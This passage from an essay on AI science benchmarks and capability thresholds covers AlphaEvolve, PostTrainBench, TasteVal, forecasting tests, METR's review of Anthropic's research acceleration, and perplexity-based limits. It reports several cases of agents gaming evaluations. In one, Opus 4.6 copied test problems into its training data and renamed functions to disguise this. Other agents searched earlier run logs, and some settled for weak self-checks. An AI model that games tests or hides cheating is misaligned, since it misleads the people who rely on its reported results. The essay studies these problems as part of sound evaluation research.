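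Lee and colleagues also compared the judge with human experts. The original authors each read three anonymous papers, and the judge agreed with all 41 of their criticisms about whether a paper had met its goal. Because the comparison counted only criticisms, a judge that faulted everything would have scored just as well. The result suggests that the judge seldom misses a failure that an expert notices, but it doesn't show how often the judge faults work that an expert would accept.

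*Into the Unknown* helps make up for the main weakness of the shadow evaluations, their small number of runs. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs and found that agents accepted weak checks of their own work in 58. In 34, an agent recognized that it had missed a requirement but only recorded the shortfall or settled for an inferior solution. Kirgis and colleagues saw much the same habits in their few runs, which involved different sciences and agents. More time didn't seem to help, since an agent's longer runs scored no better than its shorter ones.

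### Worlds with invented laws

An examiner who makes up the laws of nature can be sure that no textbook contains them. ARIA, a British agency that funds research, used this idea to test whether AI can find rules it hasn't seen before. Rowstron and Chadha (2026), in *An AI Scientist Benchmark*, describe five simulated worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each has about five hidden rules that differ from those on Earth. (As an invented example, heating a substance might make it heavier.)

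ARIA's system, Albert, divides the work among copies of a language model. One copy explores the world with simulated instruments, one proposes hypotheses, one chooses which to test, and one runs the experiment. The cycle repeats until Albert submits a theory or 24 hours have passed. Albert's score is the number of rules it states correctly.

GPT-5.5 found all five rules of the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the causal world, Gemini found every relationship and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither model found more than three of the five rules in the ecology, physics or genetics worlds. Scores had risen a lot over the previous six months, and both models are now out of date.

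The scoring is generous. ARIA ran each model three times in each world and kept the best result, so a model with a one-in-three chance of finding every rule in a single run would get a perfect score about 70% of the time. Albert also lost no points for wrong rules, although a scientist who proposed three correct laws and ten false ones would be much less helpful than one who proposed only the three correct ones.

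Some agents that could see the logs of earlier runs tried to read them to learn what previous attempts had discovered. Rowstron and Chadha don't consider this cheating, since old logs are useful evidence, but they now isolate each run so that the test measures how well agents experiment rather than how well they search files.

DiscoveryWorld is set in a fictional space colony. Ai2's *Evaluating agents for scientific discovery* (2026) describes its 120 tasks, such as finding the cause of an outbreak of illness or the equation that governs a reactor. To catch lucky guesses, DiscoveryWorld gives agents separate scores for completing the task, following a scientific process and understanding what they found.

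On the harder tasks, some of the best systems succeeded about 20% of the time, compared with about 70% for scientists with advanced degrees. The systems were about a year old when Ai2 published this comparison in April 2026, so it is weak evidence about current ones. On an easier Ai2 test, which simulates school science experiments, the best scores rose from below 10% in 2022 to the low 80s by early 2025.

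Invented worlds can test the whole cycle of guessing, experimenting and revising, but they are much tidier than the real world. The designer knows that the instruments can reveal the laws and that a handful of rules explains everything. A laboratory scientist has no such guarantee, and may work for a year before discovering that an instrument is faulty. The invented laws could also resemble patterns in the models' training data, even if the details are new. Rowstron and Chadha worry that if AI models help to generate the worlds, the tests may give the models an unfair advantage.

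Developers could also test a model on a discovery that changed science, rather than on an invented law, by training it only on texts from before the discovery. They would then give it the evidence that scientists had at the time and see whether it reaches the same conclusion. For instance, a model trained on texts up to 1914 could try to find general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

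Such a test would be difficult to run well. A single old book with a modern preface could reveal the answer. There is also far less text from before 1915 than today's models learn from, so a failure might only mean that the model had too little training text. The examiner would also know which problem turned out to matter and which measurements to include, whereas Einstein had to work that out.

A cheaper version uses an ordinary model and newer questions. RealMath, which Abouzaid and colleagues discuss in their February paper, takes questions from papers posted after a model's training cutoff, so only the most recent answers are hidden from the model.

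### Why mathematics looks so much stronger

Astra solved seven of First Proof's ten problems but wrote no valid paper for *Into the Unknown*, which came out in the same month. Neither the model's age nor leaked answers can explain the difference. The subject doesn't fully explain it either, because Astra also got 49 of 50 unpublished physics calculations right in TheoPhysEval. First Proof and TheoPhysEval used precise questions with definite answers, while the follow-up papers in *Into the Unknown* required Astra to decide which experiments would settle a question and when the evidence was good enough.

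Feedback is also easier to use in mathematics. ProofCouncil has models criticize one another's proofs, and a critic can point to the line where an argument fails. The AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations also made good criticisms, but to fix the problem of hand-picked data, the agent would have had to redesign the study. Two of the shadow evaluations' researchers observe in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that agents have made the most progress on AI research tasks where success is easy to verify. Training on checkable results may be part of the reason, though none of these tests isolates that effect.

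Part of the gap comes from which attempts are counted. OpenAI's October release left out the roughly 3,600 problems on which its model had found nothing to publish. In *Into the Unknown*, every agent had to submit something for every direction, and each submission counted. Kirgis and colleagues concede that their agents had no way to decline either, which may have pushed the TabPFN agent into writing up a negative result. But First Proof also counts every problem, so the counting method can't explain the whole gap.

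The comparison also favors mathematics because a proof is only part of a mathematician's research. In a closer equivalent to *Into the Unknown*, a system would have to develop a paper's ideas further, choose the definitions and decide which theorems are worth proving. First Proof hasn't tested this, so nobody knows whether Astra would do as well at it.

Newer models may soon improve on the weaker results. The shadow evaluations used Claude Opus 4.8, which later failed the integrity check on all 15 of its papers in *Into the Unknown*. Claude Opus 5.5 passed it on four. OpenAI's models improved from six passes with GPT-5.6 Sol to eleven with GPT-6 Astra. Progress on the scientists' own standard has been slower, and even Astra came within 10% of meeting it on only four papers.

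## Tests settled by measurement: optimisation, forecasts and laboratory work

Timing a program can show that it runs faster than any earlier one, even if nobody knows how fast such a program could be. A hurricane's path shows whether a forecast was right, and an experiment on cells can show whether a drug has the effect an AI system predicted. Unlike the open-ended papers in *Into the Unknown*, such results don't need an expert to grade them, and human knowledge doesn't limit the best possible score. But people still choose what to measure, and a system can sometimes improve its score without doing what they wanted.

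### AlphaEvolve and the value of a record

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, was an early system for beating records of this kind. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that gives each attempt a numerical score. A language model writes variations on the better programs, the evaluator runs them, and the highest-scoring programs become the starting point for the next round.

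In mathematics, AlphaEvolve usually writes programs that search for an answer. Each program has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. One slow call to a language model can therefore start a search through millions of candidates using little compute.

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It rediscovered the best known answer to most of them, found better answers to several, and did worse on some.

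One problem concerns a curve f that is never negative and is zero outside an interval of length 1/2. The aim is to find a shape that makes this ratio as small as possible:

max<sub>t</sub> ∫ f(x) f(t − x) dx ÷ (∫ f(x) dx)²

The top part is the largest overlap between the curve and its mirror image as the image slides across it. For a flat curve of height 1 and area 1/2, the largest overlap is 1/2 and the area squared is 1/4, so the ratio is 1/2 ÷ 1/4 = 2. Mathematicians had found shapes that lowered the ratio to about 1.510, and AlphaEvolve lowered it to about 1.503. Anyone with the new curve can calculate its ratio and confirm the record.

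The improvement is less than half a percent. Mathematicians have proved only that the ratio can't go below about 1.28, so the new curve may be far from the best one. Georgiev and colleagues found that the cheapest way to beat the published record was to run a cheap language model many times, at a total model cost of a few dollars.

A record is hard to beat only if people have worked hard on it. If a few specialists spent some weeks on a problem years ago, a computer may improve the last digits by searching for longer. The Hadamard problem doesn't allow such small improvements, because a matrix either works or doesn't. An improvement is more impressive if many people have recently tried to beat the record, or if the answer leads to further research. For example, AlphaEvolve's construction for another problem, about Nikodym sets, inspired a new paper by Terence Tao.

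*CodeEvolve* (2025), a similar open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

Someone also has to write the evaluator. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed at most a few hours to set up a problem, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding out which constraints and rewards would steer AlphaEvolve toward valid solutions. Deciding what to reward can be much of the work when the problem, unlike a mathematical inequality, doesn't already define a score.

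### Faster code and programming contests

AlgoTune applies the same idea to 154 programs for jobs such as compressing a file. A model repeatedly edits, times and tests its code within a fixed budget. According to Epoch AI, each result is compared with a reference program from a popular software library. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the speedups, which prevents one very large speedup from hiding many failures. If a system makes one program 100 times faster and leaves another unchanged, the ordinary average is 50.5 but the harmonic mean is about 2.

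*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) summarizes AlgoTune's original results as moderate speedups without new algorithms. Stanford AIMS Lab lists the benchmark as unsaturated (*AlgoTune*). A faster program can be useful without containing a new idea, since a programmer can often save time by avoiding repeated calculations.

ALE-Bench uses 40 problems from past contests run by the Japanese company AtCoder, on tasks such as routing and scheduling, where finding the best possible answer would take too much computing. According to Epoch AI's *ALE-Bench*, a system's score depends on where it would have ranked among the human contestants, on a scale of roughly 0 to 3,500.

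Live contests are a cleaner test, because nobody has yet discussed the solutions online. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* reports that the company's agent came 21st among about 1,000 people in a May 2025 contest. In December the agent won a four-hour contest against 804 people. The problem was to plan production with machines that make apples, machines that make those machines, and so on. Sakana AI reports that the agent made 4,773 calls to language models, at a total cost of about $1,300.

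Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected language models to struggle with it. He was impressed by the agent's search method, which he had not anticipated, but thought people were still better at one part of the task. The agent's results over many contests ranked it 66th among active contestants, so the win was not typical of its performance at the time.

In 2025 the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak narrowly beat an OpenAI model at AtCoder's world finals. The following year, AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* offered an extra 600,000 yen, the "Humanity Prevails Award", to a contestant who could beat OpenAI's model. Nobody won it, although the organizers had chosen a problem meant to favor people. Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match OpenAI's score, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers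 at a world coding competition* (2026).

A November result is weaker evidence. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), an agent's program for drawing a polygon scored higher than the human program that won a 2024 contest, but the agent's language model may have learned from published solutions to the contest problem.

### AI systems that train other AI systems

PostTrainBench measures how well an agent can do post-training, the part of AI research that turns a newly trained language model, which mostly continues text, into a useful assistant. Each agent gets one of four small models, one of seven benchmarks and ten hours on an H100, a powerful GPU. It may find its own data and choose its own methods, but may not train on the benchmark's test questions.

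In the first results, from March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the small models' average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. Their developers' own post-trained versions scored 51.1%. The original models scored 18.1% without further training when their prompts included a few worked examples. Much of the agent's gain may therefore have come from teaching the models to answer in the right format. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily this way.

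AI agents sometimes train a model to do a single task better than its developers' version does. One agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% at calling software functions correctly, compared with 67% for Google's own version. The agent only had to improve that one score, whereas Google had been building a general assistant.

Some agents cheated. Opus 4.6, which had the best score, was flagged most often, with 12 violations in 84 runs. In one case it copied test problems into the training data and changed the function names, which made the copying harder to notice. Another agent loaded all of GPQA and repeated it ten times. An AI judge checked for violations, and flagged runs received only the original model's score.

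Later work suggests that carrying out the training is no longer the main difficulty. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) examined 1,338 runs and found that agents reliably completed the training and improved their models. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), a separate set of six AI-building tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 beat human-built software or models on five. On the sixth, post-training, it roughly matched them, scoring 0.533 against 0.539.

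Developers may also start training agents for this kind of test. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a way to produce large numbers of post-training tasks for agents to learn from. Such training could make agents better at real post-training work, but it would also make a higher PostTrainBench score weaker evidence that they can do unfamiliar research.

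### Deciding which experiment to run

An agent can do well on PostTrainBench by writing good code, choosing good experiments, or both. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tried to measure the choice of experiments separately. The model being tested describes an experiment in words. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results, without knowing whether a person or a model is giving the instructions.

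The benchmark has eight secret tasks in AI research, including choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 and 120 hours in total. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, including people who had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each task with the same coding agent and the same limits, and the best attempt at each task became the standard for comparison.

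The main result compares the computing time the model and the expert need to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient on average (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it was probably better than the best experts at these tasks, but the size of its lead is uncertain. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an attempt by an expert, including salary.

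Since December 2025, the best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months, while their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only about every 14.6 months. Being 2.3 times as efficient therefore doesn't mean getting results 2.3 times as good.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the final submissions by how original they were. Most followed a known recipe or combined existing methods. Some changed a method, but none contained a newly invented component. None of the experts' submissions did either. Of those, 20% followed known recipes, 72% combined methods and 8% changed one. So the results don't show that people are more inventive than models. The tasks may simply reward combining known methods well.

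TasteVal does not test the choice of a problem, which Jaffe and Sherburn count as part of research taste. It also provides a quick and reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld that score from Claude Opus 5.0 on four tasks, its efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The second figure is unfair to the model because the experts had the score, and with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant.

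The models were also worse at recognizing when an improvement might be luck. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between repeated runs, then ignored gains smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

### Forecasts of storms and experiments

Choosing a good experiment involves guessing how it will turn out. Researchers can test such guesses by recording a forecast and waiting for the result. Nobody knows the answer until the event happens, so it can't leak into training data or be wrong because an expert miscalculated.

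Hurricane forecasts are a good example because they can be checked within days. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's three-day forecasts are, on average, as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Michael Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) compares the DeepMind model with the center's official forecasts for the 2026 season up to September 6. The model predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30% at five days, and their strength about equally well.

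The exact margin could change, because part of one season has few storms and forecasts for the same storm often share an error. But the model made its predictions before anyone knew the outcome, and the center's forecasters are hard to beat.

Few laboratory experiments produce results on such a regular schedule. In *SciPredict* (2026), Sehwag, Lau and colleagues used recently published results instead of waiting for new ones. They wrote 405 questions about physics, chemistry and biology experiments reported in papers that first appeared after March 31, 2025. The models had no web access, so they couldn't look up the results.

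The models answered 14–26% of the questions correctly, compared with about 20% for human experts in the relevant subfields. These scores are low. About 40% of the questions offered three or four choices, so if each had one right answer, guessing on those alone would score about 10–13% overall.

The experts' confidence was a much better guide to their accuracy than the models' confidence was. Experts were correct about 5% of the time when they thought only an experiment could give the answer, and about 80% of the time when they thought the outcome was highly predictable. The models were correct about 20% of the time, however confident they were. A laboratory could skip some experiments based on the experts' most confident predictions, but the models' confidence would be little help in choosing which ones.

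All the models in that test came out in 2025 or earlier. Gemini 3 Pro had the best score on Scale AI's *SciPredict* leaderboard, at 25.3%. *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a related task in November. An agent had up to eight hours to rank a set of experiments by their measured results, and could search the web and run simulations. One task was to rank 13 versions of a chemical reaction that differed in a single ingredient.

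The score is a rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect order and random orders average 0. With four experiments, swapping two neighbors in the perfect order gives 0.8, and moving the third to first place gives 0.4. The best agent averaged 0.478 on 100 tasks from published papers, and the weakest averaged 0.227. These scores are on a different scale from SciPredict's, so comparing the two doesn't show how much models have improved.

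Agents with web access could have looked up published results, even though the rules forbade it. Tu and colleagues therefore added 16 tasks based on unpublished experiments with antibodies, battery electrolytes and chemical reactions. Twelve of the 13 agents did significantly better than chance on these, so leaked answers can't explain all of their success.

More computing didn't help much. GPT-6 Astra typically took 4.8 times as long at its highest effort setting as at medium, with no detectable improvement. The agents' answers also correlated more strongly with one another (0.52 on average) than with the measurements (0.33), so a scientist who got the same answer from several models could easily be too confident in it. Some agents ran sophisticated simulations of a quantity that was easy to calculate but didn't determine the result.

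### Ideas tested in the laboratory

In these forecasting tests, people had already designed the experiments. An AI system can also propose its own idea for a laboratory to test. In the Scientific Challenge Atlas's scheme, such an idea falls under questions that only new measurements can settle.

One such idea came from C2S-Scale, a model that Google and Yale University trained on gene activity in individual cells. Tumors can escape the immune system when their cells display too few protein fragments for immune cells to recognize. The model simulated the effects of more than 4,000 drugs and predicted that silmitasertib would make tumor cells display more of these fragments, but only when a low level of interferon, an immune signal, was also present (Azizi and Perozzi, 2025, *How a Gemma model helped discover a new potential cancer therapy pathway*).

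The researchers then tested the prediction on a type of human cell that was not in the model's training data. Silmitasertib alone had no effect and a low dose of interferon alone had a modest one, but together they increased the display by about 50%, so neither substance explained the result by itself. The team saw the effect repeatedly, though replication by another laboratory would be stronger evidence.

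The idea was fairly close to existing research. Scientists already knew that silmitasertib blocks an enzyme that can affect the immune system, but according to Google, nobody had reported that the drug itself increases this display.

Robin, a system from FutureHouse, proposed treating dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, by helping the cells that support the retina clear away debris. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) report in *Robin* that ripasudil, one of the drugs the system selected, increased this activity in cultured cells. People did the laboratory work, and Robin analyzed the data and proposed a further experiment. In that experiment, a gene for a pump that removes fats from cells was more active, which may help explain the drug's effect.

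Ripasudil was already used in Japan to treat glaucoma. Ghareeb and colleagues say nobody had proposed it for dry macular degeneration, so the new part was connecting an existing drug with another disease. Both this result and the silmitasertib result come from cells in a dish, not from patients.

Neither result gives a general success rate. Co-Scientist's leukaemia test is a little more informative because the researchers also counted the drugs that failed, but people chose which of the system's suggestions to test.

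### Better numbers and better explanations

These tests differ in how soon they give an answer and in how a system or its developer could exploit them.

| Test | Time to a result | Main cost | A way to game it | What success provides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization | Seconds to hours for most scores | Computing | Exploit a flaw in the scoring program | A better program, model or mathematical object |
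| Research choices | Up to five days per attempt in TasteVal | Computing and expert comparisons | Train on data reserved for checking | A better result and a record of the experiments |
| Forecasts | Days for a storm, often months for a study | Waiting and collecting outcomes | Look up the answer or choose easy events | An accurate prediction, perhaps without a reason |
| Laboratory tests | Often weeks or longer | Staff, equipment and materials | Report only the ideas that worked | Evidence about a proposed cause or treatment |

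Optimisation tests give the quickest answers, but a system that can try thousands of programs may also find ways to raise its score without improving the solution. GSO, another benchmark for faster code, now reports a second score that penalises tricks such as storing answers in advance or interfering with the test software. A system can't manipulate a hurricane to make its forecast look accurate, but a developer could still publish only its best forecasts.

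Benchmarks that test forecasts about experiments are expensive to build. SciPredict cost $336,000 and took 7,380 hours of expert time, even though other scientists had already done the laboratory work.

An accurate hurricane forecast can help people decide whether to evacuate even if nobody can explain it, just as a correct proof can be useful even if nobody understands it. But a scientist who wants to apply a result to a new case usually needs to know why it happened, and a model's stated reason may have had nothing to do with its success.

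*Predictive Credit* (2026) describes a way to test whether an explanation helps predict an experiment's result. A forecasting model predicts the result from the experiment's plan alone, then from the plan with an explanation written for that experiment, and then from the plan with an explanation written for a different one. If the experiment's own explanation improves the forecast no more than the other one does, its content has not helped, though the extra text may have.

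## Safety decisions when no test is hard enough

AI developers also use tests to decide whether a model is safe to release. A faster program or a new theorem shows that a model can do at least that much, but a safety policy usually requires evidence of an upper bound, a stated level that the model's ability does not exceed. Developers usually argue that a model would have to manage certain tasks before it could cause a certain harm, and that the model they tested failed those tasks.

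### What a failure rules out

This argument works only if passing the test is easier than causing the harm. Suppose a model can't automate AI research unless it can repair a training program that an experienced engineer repairs in a day. Failing the repair then rules out the harm, but passing tells the examiner little, because research takes many other skills. The examiner has to find a harder test. Eventually the model passes every test that is clearly easier than causing the harm. The remaining tests may be harder than causing it, so a model could fail them all and still be dangerous.

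Open problems are the extreme case. Solving one can be striking evidence of a model's abilities, but failing provides very little evidence of their limits. A model that can't prove a famous conjecture might still be able to run a laboratory's experiments or break into a computer network. The problem may also have no solution, as is very likely true of at least a tenth of the problems on Epoch AI's list.

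Even when a problem has a solution, a model may fail to find it because of a small budget or bad luck, as GPT-6 Astra's uneven results on the Erdős conjectures showed.

### When the tasks run out

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, developed one of the best-known measures of what they can do. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which that chance is 50%.

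To find that point, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. By early 2026, the best models could reliably do all but about a dozen tasks in the set. METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was 60 hours. METR had too few long tasks to tell whether the model's limit was a day and a half of a person's work or a week and a half.

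Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's estimate for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, as "at least" 16 hours, near the top of what METR could measure without new tasks. A lower bound like this can't support a claim that a model is too weak to be dangerous.

A METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity in early 2026, estimated the cost of new tasks. If two people attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours, the human baselines alone need 2 × 50 × 32 = 3,200 hours of specialist work, which the researcher thought could easily cost over a million dollars. That seems about right, since the expert attempts in TasteVal cost $9,123 on average, or about $900,000 for a hundred.

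A million dollars is not much for a company that trains frontier models. Time is probably the bigger obstacle, because writing the tasks, checking them and recording the baselines takes months, and models may pass the tasks before the set is finished. The researcher expected that if progress continued at the same rate, by mid-2027 no score on a benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous capabilities.

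One of several suggestions from readers was to use unsolved problems, such as those on Epoch AI's list or in new rounds of First Proof. Several models can try a new batch at the same time, before any solutions leak. This is a good way to compare models, but it doesn't provide the missing upper bound. Another reader thought that moving to unsolved problems would mean admitting that AI already matches people at everything they do reliably and measurably. Others replied that this holds only for things that are also cheap to measure, and that proving theorems is a narrow skill, closer to playing chess than to doing most jobs.

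Someone else suggested a pilot study on real work that needs doing anyway. This may be the most practical idea, because the value of the work offsets part of the test's expense. But somebody still has to judge the results, and scientists found it slow and difficult to review papers written by agents. Other readers proposed video games or simulated businesses, where scores wouldn't saturate because a system can always do better. However, nobody knows what score would mean that a model is dangerous.

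The researcher's last point is that all these efforts assume the models really are below the dangerous level, and better tests would not address this. If models keep improving, that assumption will stop being true at some point, and an accurate test will then give an alarming result. A developer who can't find a reassuring test may therefore have either a measurement problem or a dangerous model.

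### Asking the staff

Anthropic had used automated tests to show that its earlier models fell short of ASL-4, a level in its safety policy that calls for stronger precautions. Opus 4.6 reached the top of those tests, so Anthropic asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. They said no.

They were probably right, but the survey was weak evidence. If one in ten of Anthropic's researchers had thought the model could do this, a random group of 16 would have included none of them about 19% of the time. The question also concerned full automation, so the researchers would have given the same answer about a model that doubled the speed of research without replacing anyone.

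In May 2026, METR made a similar criticism of Anthropic's February risk report, which also used a staff survey. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and lack of finer answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a no. The report also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, so other outsiders could not repeat the analysis.

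METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone, but it was persuaded by evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated an important field. This is a reasonable way to judge a model that people have used for months, but the evidence came too late to help decide whether to release it.

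Employees may also misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In an earlier METR trial, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. *wunan's shortform* quotes a thread about Opus 4.5 in which Anthropic's heaviest users reported that their productivity had doubled at the median and more than tripled on average. The thread's writer suspected these figures were inflated.

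Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* casts doubt on a later figure, a fourfold gain in productivity. If that figure were literally true, AI would be as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee work four hours for each hour they work now, including time spent thinking and in meetings. Staff who report a fourfold gain may have been thinking only of their coding. The early trial isn't decisive either, since the developers in it had little experience with AI and used much weaker models.

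### Measuring the speed of research

Anthropic's newer safety policy has a threshold that doesn't depend on any particular set of tasks. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes its two conditions. First, Anthropic must see, or expect to see, its models' abilities improve twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the speedup must plausibly come from AI doing research rather than from other causes, such as faster growth in computing power.

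A rate of progress has no maximum score, so this threshold avoids one problem with exams, but it is difficult to measure. For example, Anthropic has reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research. Suppose code and all other work matter equally, so that research output is proportional to the square root of the amount of code. Eight times as much code then gives about 2.8 times as much research. If AI also writes twice as many lines to do the same job, useful code has increased only fourfold and research has doubled. Progress would rise by less, because it also depends on computing power.

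Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to "saturate", according to Benzinga (2026). The company thought that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the report. Its central estimate there was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

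The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, so a policy that depends on which side of the line the estimate falls on gives the developer a lot of discretion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

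Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement.) Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data on automation and concluded that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027. This measure comes closer to showing who produces the new ideas than a count of lines does, but someone has to decide what counts as leading. A researcher who rejects nine of a model's ten proposals and pursues the other has arguably led the work, even if the model suggested every step.

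METR then carried out the most thorough outside study so far, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing and staff. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

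Their main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR's two possible explanations were that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

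METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speedup, though it thought other factors had probably mattered in late 2025. AI still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks the findings show that Anthropic has crossed its threshold. That is a fair reading of the central estimate, but the confidence interval includes values above and below two.

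The index is also affected by saturation, because it is built from benchmarks and METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. The tasks also have clear answers, so Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers it unclear how well the result applies to more complicated work. This doubt is worth taking seriously, given the agents that failed to write acceptable research papers.

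Readers can't check METR's main conclusion because most of the key evidence is missing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove anything that was not public, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. This is plausible, because details of how a company speeds up its research would be useful to its competitors, and publishing them could worsen the acceleration that the threshold is meant to catch. But a company could give the same reason for withholding information that was only embarrassing.

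METR at least made the redactions visible by listing the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. It took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free model use, and it disclosed that one member of the team had declined a job offer from the company. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety. Outsiders can weigh these facts when deciding how far to trust METR, but they have to rely on its judgment of the evidence they cannot see.

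### A measure that needs no answer key

Measuring pretraining loss requires neither task lists nor staff opinions. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict text one token at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 0.69, while 1/10 gives 2.30. Developers average this loss over text they kept out of the training data. Perplexity expresses the average loss on another scale. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose between two equally likely tokens.

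Testing a model on next-token prediction doesn't require an answer key, because the right answer is the next token in the text. Examiners also don't need to keep finding harder problems. A model can keep improving until its prediction error reaches the minimum set by the randomness in the text, and nobody knows what that minimum is.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives these measurements for OpenAI's models and proposes them as a shared basis for safety standards. Log-perplexity (the loss itself) was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and that OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70.

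Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models predicting code that OpenAI wrote. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve may be an artifact of the measurement, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. OpenAI acknowledges that it had little held-out data. Mowshowitz doubts Ord's explanation, but outsiders can't easily settle the matter because one company supplied all the measurements.

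Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until people had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. This rule would not require anyone to prove that a model lacks a particular capability.

Choosing the loss limit is the hard part. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The link between a loss of 0.76 and new mathematics became clear only after a model had done the mathematics. A limit of 0.70 might be reached well before a dangerous ability appears or just after.

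Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and praised loss as a research tool, but argued that a limit based on loss would be incomplete. The main problem is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results. Much of the recent progress on hard problems came from this stage.

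Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, but their scores on the AECI were 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's models differ even more, as figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) show:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
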